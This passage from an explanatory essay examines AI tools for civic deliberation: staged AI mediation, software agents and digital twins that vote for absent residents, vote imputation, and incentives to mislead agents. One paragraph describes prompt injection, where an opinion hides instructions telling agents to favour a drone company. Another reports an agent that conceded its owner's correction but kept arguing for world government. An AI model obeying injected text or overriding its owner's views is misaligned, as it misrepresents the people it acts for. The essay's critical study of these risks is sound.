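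One proposal is to build agreement in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and a machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. A city of a million would need six levels.

Minorities could lose influence at each level. If every statement reflected only the majority view at its table, and a majority required six votes out of ten, a well-placed group making up 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the population could control the final statement. Random seating would make that very unlikely, but a view held by 30% of residents would still be in the minority at most tables and could disappear after a level or two. The machine gave extra weight to minorities in groups of five, which might prevent this, but nobody has tested it over several levels.

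Participants' time is a bigger obstacle to speed. The machine writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back. A million residents spending 15 minutes each on one question would use 250,000 hours. *Habermolt* proposes that software agents deliberate for them, which raises the separate problem of whether agents can speak for absent people.

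Many residents might also decline to take part. A study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The city might then hear mainly from people who are comfortable with new technology, who may also be more comfortable with drones.

### Paying people to find out

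Residents could also become better informed without discussion. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies people who do not know what an option is worth to them but could find out with some effort. One of its proposals is majority rule with betting.

Suppose the city invites 1,001 randomly chosen residents to decide between the ban and limits. Each first predicts the margin of the vote, and then everyone votes. The city adopts the majority's choice and pays people according to how accurate their predictions were. It does not pay them to vote for either side.

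The payment might be $1,000 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of error. A resident who has read only the company's brochure expects limits to win by 20 points. If they win by 2, her error is 18 points and costs her $324. If she had first gone to a noise demonstration, she could have learned something about how other people would vote from her own reaction. If that had reduced her error to 3 points, she would have lost only $9. An hour at the demonstration would have earned her $315, far more than the half a cent that an hour's reading was worth to a voter in a city of a million.

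The bets are meant to correct errors that many people share, because adding more people does not cancel those out. If many residents underestimate the noise for the same reason, anyone who learns the actual noise level can better predict how informed residents will vote. In the best case, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated and largely cancel out.

The best case is not guaranteed. If everybody expects the others to vote based on the brochure, they can predict the result without learning anything. For such cases, Camara and colleagues prove only that their mechanisms do no worse than choosing the option that looked better at the start. They also assume that the city can recruit as many people and pay as much as it likes, and the simple version with majority voting needs further strong assumptions. Residents who agreed in advance how to vote could also predict the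 margin and collect the money without learning anything.

The most important assumption for a new issue is that each person has a value to discover and can learn it with finite effort. On the constructive view, the nurse may have no such value. If the word "forbid" makes people more favourable to drones, a resident could win her bet by predicting that effect without getting any closer to knowing what she wants.

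### Whose preference it is

When only a sample deliberates, the result is at best a prediction of what everyone else would think if they had deliberated too. Revel and Pénigaud describe it as a hypothetical public will, formed on options that the organisers chose. The other residents have not changed their minds, and most of them have not heard the arguments.

Australia's deliberative poll shows how far preferences formed through deliberation can diverge from those of the voting public. Among participants who had a first choice, support for a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% before the weekend of deliberation to 64% afterwards. In the national referendum in November 1999, about 55% of voters rejected that proposal. Participants answered 76% of the factual questions correctly at the end, up from 52% at the start. Supporters of deliberation could say that the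 country would have voted differently if it had known as much. Opponents could reply that the constitution belonged to the millions who voted, not to the 343 people in the sample. The comparison is imperfect, because some people who wanted an elected president may have voted no in the hope of getting one later.

The claim that a sample represents everyone would be stronger if separate samples reached the same conclusion. Two of the Texas polls offered the same four electricity policies, and in both the Condorcet winner changed from wind and solar power to conservation. Three others shared a slightly different list. Conservation ended as the winner in two of them and renewable energy in the third, but the utilities served different areas, so the results may differ because residents' preferences did.

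A city could run several panels at once and have different people write the briefing materials for each. If the panels all made the same choice, the council would have good reason to think most residents would make it too after similar discussion. If the choice depended on who had written the materials, the panels' decisions would be no better evidence of what the public wants than an ordinary poll.

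Even an accurate prediction would leave the nurse with a decision she had not agreed to. Fulay and colleagues tested whether people accept decisions more readily when they can see why others wanted them. Some of the 181 participants explored a display of other participants' predicted support for a policy, along with recordings of the experiences behind their views. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more. A similar display might help the nurse accept drones as the outcome of a fair process, but she would still prefer a ban, so the city should not count her acceptance as a vote for drones.

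The city could instead leave the decision to all residents and give them the panel's findings before they vote. Oregon began doing this in 2010, when panels of about two dozen voters studied ballot measures and wrote statements for the official voters' pamphlet. If the city first sent the panel's statement to a random half of residents, it could see whether residents who were not on the panel found the same arguments convincing.

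## Whether software agents can answer for absent people

A panel's statement can help the residents who vote, but most of the million will never open the app. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) takes up César Hidalgo's 2018 proposal for including them. In an augmented democracy, each citizen would have a software agent that learns her political preferences and helps her take part in far more decisions than she has time for. Krier's personal agents would do similar work.

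If the nurse has already said what she thinks of delivery drones, her agent only has to report it. On a new issue, the agent has to extrapolate from its records of what she has said or done about other things. Where those records give little guidance, the underlying language model's default tendencies can shape the answer.

### What makes an agent faithful

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an agent by its effect on the group. An agent represents a person faithfully if the group reaches an outcome that is worth as much to its members, on average, as the one they would have reached with the person present. The agent need not copy everything the person would have said. The nurse's agent can write more politely than she would, as long as the council gets the same objection to morning flights. But an agent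 that matches her closely at each step may still fail, because small differences can build up over several rounds.

Whether an agent is faithful also depends on the decision procedure. An agent that knows the nurse's favourite policy but guesses her second choice is faithful under plurality rule, though it may not be under the Borda count.

This standard works better for small groups than for cities. A single vote among a million almost never changes the result, so if an agent replaced only the nurse, it could vote at random and pass. Two agents that swapped the nurse's ranking with the engineer's would also pass under any rule that treats voters equally. A city would therefore need to check whether replacing all absent residents at once changes the outcome, and whether each agent's answers match its owner's.

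Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on data from 2,290 people in Britain who had used the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator described in the previous section, in groups of three to five. They replaced only the participants' criticisms of the draft statements, with criticisms written by language models that had read each person's opinion. When the models had been trained on other participants' criticisms, the final statements scored almost as well as the originals, even if models wrote all of a group's criticisms. Models without this training did worse.

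Replacing one member made less difference than replacing everyone, apparently because the mediator ignored unusual criticisms. This exposes a weakness in the standard. An agent for someone with an unusual view can look faithful merely because the procedure would have ignored that person anyway. The scores were also software predictions of how much people would agree with each statement, rather than the people's own ratings.

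The test provides little evidence about new issues, because every agent started with its owner's opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues recommend using such agents to simulate decisions while designing a procedure, not to replace people in real decisions.

### Filling in the votes nobody cast

Online platforms already predict missing votes. On Polis and Remesh, most participants vote on only a small share of the submitted proposals. In one consultation about the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals. That is about 16 votes each, or less than 0.4% of all possible votes.

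Preference inference means predicting how a person would have voted on something they did not vote on. Polis fills each missing vote with the average vote on that proposal before it sorts people into opinion groups. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and 70% of voters support a ban on night flights while 30% oppose it, everyone who did not vote on the ban gets 0.4. This preserves the average but makes people who cast few votes look alike.

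Other methods make a separate prediction for each person. Collaborative filtering bases it on the votes of people with similar voting records. If eight of the ten residents who voted like the nurse on lorries and leaf blowers also want to ban morning drones, it predicts that she does too.

Factorisation gives every person and every proposal a short list of numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known votes. Suppose the nurse's numbers are 2 and −1, and the ban's are 1 and 0.5. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 1.5, which a standard formula converts into an 82% chance that she supports the ban. A new proposal has no votes from which to calculate its numbers, so some methods start from its wording instead.

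Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested how well methods that predict people's votes preserve the overall pattern of opinion. They released data from four consultations with nearly 90,000 participants and more than a million votes, and added ten existing datasets from Polis and Remesh. They hid some of the votes, predicted them, and compared the predictions with the real votes.

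Their main measure of accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for votes in favour and one for votes against. Two methods can have the same average and still give a council very different pictures. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hidden votes support a medical drone service:

| Method | Supporters predicted correctly | Opponents predicted correctly | Average of the two | Support the council would see |
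|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

Only method C shows the true level of support. Method A makes a popular proposal look evenly contested.

The real results were similar. The most accurate method ranked only fifth or sixth on three measures of how well it preserved the pattern of opinion, and accuracy explained between 5% and 14% of the variation in those measures. Lequeu and colleagues also used the real votes to calculate a range of plausible support for each proposal. No method kept support within that range for more than 95% of proposals in any consultation.

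They also looked at groups defined by age, gender or politics. On a typical proposal, even the best method's estimate of support was off by about 22 percentage points for the group it misjudged most. Part of this error may be due to small samples, since two of the three consultations with data on these groups averaged only about six votes per proposal.

Knowing more of each person's votes made individual predictions more accurate but hardly improved the estimates of overall support. Collecting more data about each resident might therefore not give the council a better estimate of that support. The hidden votes came from people who had taken part, so the test does not measure how well these methods predict the views of people who never vote.

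### An agent that works from memory

*Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name on which agents go further and write opinions for their owners. By May 2026 it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its owner in a chat and saves what it learns in a text file, its memory.
2. At intervals that the owner chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient.
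3. It writes a short opinion based on that memory. The owner can instead send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her on the topic.
4. It reads the other opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the site combines the agents' rankings by the Schulze method.
6. Whenever an agent adds a statement or an owner edits something, the site recounts.

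The Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, each of which is only as strong as its narrowest win. Suppose 60% prefer the ban to limits, 55% prefer limits to free permission, and 52% prefer free permission to the ban. The ban's chain to free permission, through limits, has a strength of 55%, while free permission's direct win over the ban has a strength of only 52%. The ban's direct win over limits has a strength of 60%, while the chain from limits back to the ban, through free permission, has a strength of 52%. The ban is stronger in both comparisons, so it wins.

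When somebody adds a statement, the site provisionally inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, and agents can move it later. This placement can affect the result, although *Habermolt* calls it an unbiased starting position. The million residents in the first section, who divide into three blocs, each rank three policies. That list has no middle position, so a new proposal for a medical-only service would have to go just above or just below each resident's second choice. If it goes just above, it beats the ban by 600,000 to 400,000, free permission by 650,000 to 350,000 and limits by 750,000 to 250,000, which makes it the Condorcet winner before anybody has considered it. If it goes just below, it loses to limits unanimously. A city that updated its results continuously would have to wait until the agents had ranked a new proposal before counting it.

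The winning statements also tended to be vague. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best matched the agents' opinions, but those statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a government could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements matched the opinions less well.

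### Opinions that sound alike

*Habermolt* measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, to see whether agents expressed their owners' individual views. Software turned each opinion into a list of numbers and scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the closest possible match.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the site | 0.745 | 766 |
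| By an agent running elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", even though almost all of the agents in that deliberation had substantial memories. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more similar opinions. This suggests that the agents often expressed the language model's usual view of a topic instead of their owner's. Agents running elsewhere, which probably used a wider range of models, wrote equally similar opinions, so a city might not solve the problem by letting residents choose their supplier.

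The similarity of agents' statements is only an indirect measure of how faithfully they represent their owners. Agents whose owners agree should say similar things, but agents that invented opinions at random would look very diverse. The interview group is also small, and people who sit through an interview may hold more distinctive views or choose more divisive topics. A more direct test would be to have absent owners answer the question themselves before seeing what their agents had written.

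Owners can correct their agents, but few do. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight ever revised one, even though the site sends each user a weekly email about an action that seems likely to misrepresent them. The other 83 may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them.

Several of the corrections softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "always" to "generally". The site's instructions may contribute to such overstatement, because they tell agents to open with a clear claim and forbid words such as "however". Other users asked for simpler language or added a consideration that the agent had left out. One wrote that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

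Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not those it has already submitted elsewhere. If the nurse's agent has wrongly said in ten deliberations that she welcomes new technology, she has to find and correct all ten statements. The site also cannot distinguish edits that correct the agent's mistakes from edits that reflect a change of mind.

### How well a digital twin knows its owner

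A digital twin is a model that tries to answer as a particular person would. An earlier study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and reported that they predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own earlier answers did. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, caution that familiar survey questions may have been in the models' training data. They ran 19 studies, many with new questions, on 1,784 people who had each already answered more than 500 questions. They gave a language model those earlier answers and compared its predictions with what the same people went on to say:

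| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's usual answers | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer was to its owner's on the response scale, so a twin that always gives a typical answer can score well without using any information about its owner. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that comparing two residents' twins shows which resident likes drones more only about 56% of the time. Newer models did not help much, and the best version that Peng and colleagues tried reached 0.23. The twins did worse than average on political questions.

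Some of the twins' errors would remain even when averaged across a city. Their average answers differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to turn an even split into a majority of about 64% if opinions follow a bell curve. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which can exaggerate a majority. Suppose residents rate drones from −10 to 10, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, so that 58% rate them above zero. If the twins' ratings had the same average but half the spread, 66% would be above zero.

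Some errors were also systematic. Twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people's answers were, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If their answers about drones were similarly favorable, the company would gain votes from residents who had never expressed an opinion. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so they would represent those residents better.

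Predictions that are mediocre for individuals can still be useful for a group. Gudiño-Rosero analysed an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which 267 people chose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies all came from the two main candidates' programmes. He trained language models on half the participants and used personal details to predict the choices of the rest. The best model was right 77% of the time. In most comparisons, the models did better than assuming that people preferred the policies of the candidate closest to their politics.

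The models helped more with the group's overall ranking. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained only 30% of the variation in how popular each policy was among all 267. When a model trained on those few people's choices predicted the choices of about 50 others, the figure rose to about 75%. The gain was much smaller when the initial sample was larger. The test also used new people but the same policies, so the training data included some participants' judgments of each policy, which a city would not have for a new one.

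### Telling an agent or showing it

Agents might do better if people gave them better information. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The participants then chose from 13 new but similar pairs. An agent that saw only their earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about them.

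As few as two well-chosen examples were as useful as the written instructions, mainly because people found it hard to describe what they wanted. When a language model wrote the instructions from a participant's choices, the agent did about as well as with the choices themselves. An agent may therefore learn more about its owner's views on drones from answers to a few concrete questions than from "I care about the environment". For example, it could ask whether its owner would accept 20 flights a day in exchange for free medicine deliveries.

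People were also poor at judging which agent represented them more accurately. When one agent was more accurate, only 56% of people chose it, which was not clearly better than chance. This undermines the idea that residents could protect themselves by choosing their agents carefully.

Agents with the same information can choose differently depending on which company's model they run on. For about a quarter of choices, a person's instructions and earlier behaviour pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, when agents had both the instructions and the record of behaviour, those running on Anthropic's Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for those running on OpenAI's GPT. If the nurse says she dislikes drones but often pays for fast delivery, her vote could depend on which company's model she uses.

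Lotteries are an easy test because the new choices had the same few features as the old ones. A vote on drones may raise a new concern, such as cameras over bedrooms, and a resident's past purchases may show nothing about how much she minds them.

### Standing in for regular voters

An agent should have an easier task if its owner only occasionally misses a vote. Shah and colleagues studied this under perpetual voting, which gives more weight to people who have lost past votes. Some of these rules treat absent voters as losers, so someone who stays away for months returns with extra voting power. Agents could prevent this by voting for absent members.

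In their simulations, 20 voters choose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Each option has a separate score for each of five features, such as cost. A voter gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted scores and approves any option above her personal threshold. Her agent estimates the weights and the threshold from her past votes. If the nurse has approved only quiet options, for example, her agent gives a high weight to quiet.

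The agents restored most of the fairness lost through absences, and their benefits held up well until voters missed more than half the rounds, which left the agents too few votes to learn from. But the simulated voters never changed their minds, and they followed the same formula that the agents used to predict them, with only a little noise. Real voters might change their minds or not follow the formula. An agent also could not learn how much its owner cares about privacy if privacy had never come up in an earlier vote.

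Shah and colleagues also checked whether the agents changed the results. They counted an outcome as acceptable if either the full electorate or the voters who turned up would have chosen it. This test can show that agents rarely produce a result neither group would have chosen, but not that they bring the result closer to what absent voters want. If 60% of those present favour a ban and 55% of all voters oppose it, the test would accept the ban or its rejection.

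### Misleading one's own agent

A perfectly faithful agent passes on whatever its owner tells it, including a lie. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) applies game theory to such agents. As with the clerk who played the game for residents in an earlier example, owners can safely tell the agent the truth only under a suitable voting rule.

Suppose the city sets the number of daily flights over a street at the average of what the agents report. The nurse wants 10, the shopkeeper 20 and the engineer 30, so the average is 20. If the nurse tells her agent that she wants none, the average falls to about 17, which is closer to the 10 she wants. Using the median would remove her incentive to exaggerate, because it stays at 20 however low a number she reports.

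An unfaithful agent can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three residents want 6, 10 and 30 flights. Each agent reports a number halfway between its owner's answer and 20, the underlying model's usual answer, much as the digital twins drifted towards the model's usual answers. The agents report 13, 15 and 25, so the median is 15. If the resident who wants 10 claims to want none, her agent reports 10, her true preference, and the median falls to 13, which is closer to what she wants.

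A lie to an agent may also last longer than a lie on a ballot. If the nurse exaggerates her dislike of noise to win the drone vote, her agent may remember it and later oppose a night bus she needs. She therefore has a reason to be honest if the agent handles many decisions for her, but a weaker one if she can delete the memory afterwards.

Other people may also try to mislead an agent. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that a language model will read. On a site like Habermolt, where agents read every opinion before proposing a statement, an opinion could contain instructions to favour the drone company.

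### Better than not being counted

The best argument for agents is that the city otherwise ignores absent people. In the earlier example, support for a ban was 60% among the app's 300,000 users, 45% among other residents and 49.5% across the city. If agents voted for the absent residents and were right 70% of the time about supporters and opponents alike, they would record 48% support in that group. The citywide result would then be 51.6%, much closer to the true 49.5%, but the ban would still win without the support of a majority of residents.

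A random sample would do better in this case. If 1,000 of the absent residents answered, the city could usually estimate total support to within about two points. It could also use their answers to measure the agents' average error and correct for it. If the agents were 70% accurate, this simple correction would give a slightly less precise estimate than the sample alone. At 90% accuracy, the estimate would be as precise as one from a sample about two and a half times as large.

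The case for agents is stronger when there are too many questions to put to a sample of people, such as thousands of proposals on a platform or small decisions about individual streets. The city could then check the agents' accuracy by asking people a random selection of those questions. Lequeu and colleagues think inference should be used only to complement a consultation that already has broad and representative participation. Showing the predicted votes separately from the real ones would at least let residents see how much of a majority came from software.

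An agent does not have to answer every question. Habermolt's agents have instructions to say that they have no clear position if their memory gives no clear signal. But the agents themselves judge whether they know enough, and the 36 opinions with the same opening words suggest that they can be too confident. Abstaining can also skew the result. If agents know less about residents who rarely go online and abstain for them more often, the vote will again leave those residents out.

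Asking the owner is often better than predicting her answer. If the city has 100 open questions in a week, an agent could answer those on which its owner has a clear record and ask her about the two or three that matter most to her. This would take longer, and the agent's wording could influence a preference she is still forming. But she would know that the city was making the decision, and she could say that she had no view yet. If 400,000 residents said the same, the council would have good reason to hold trial flights before deciding, whereas predicting their votes would have hidden how many were undecided.
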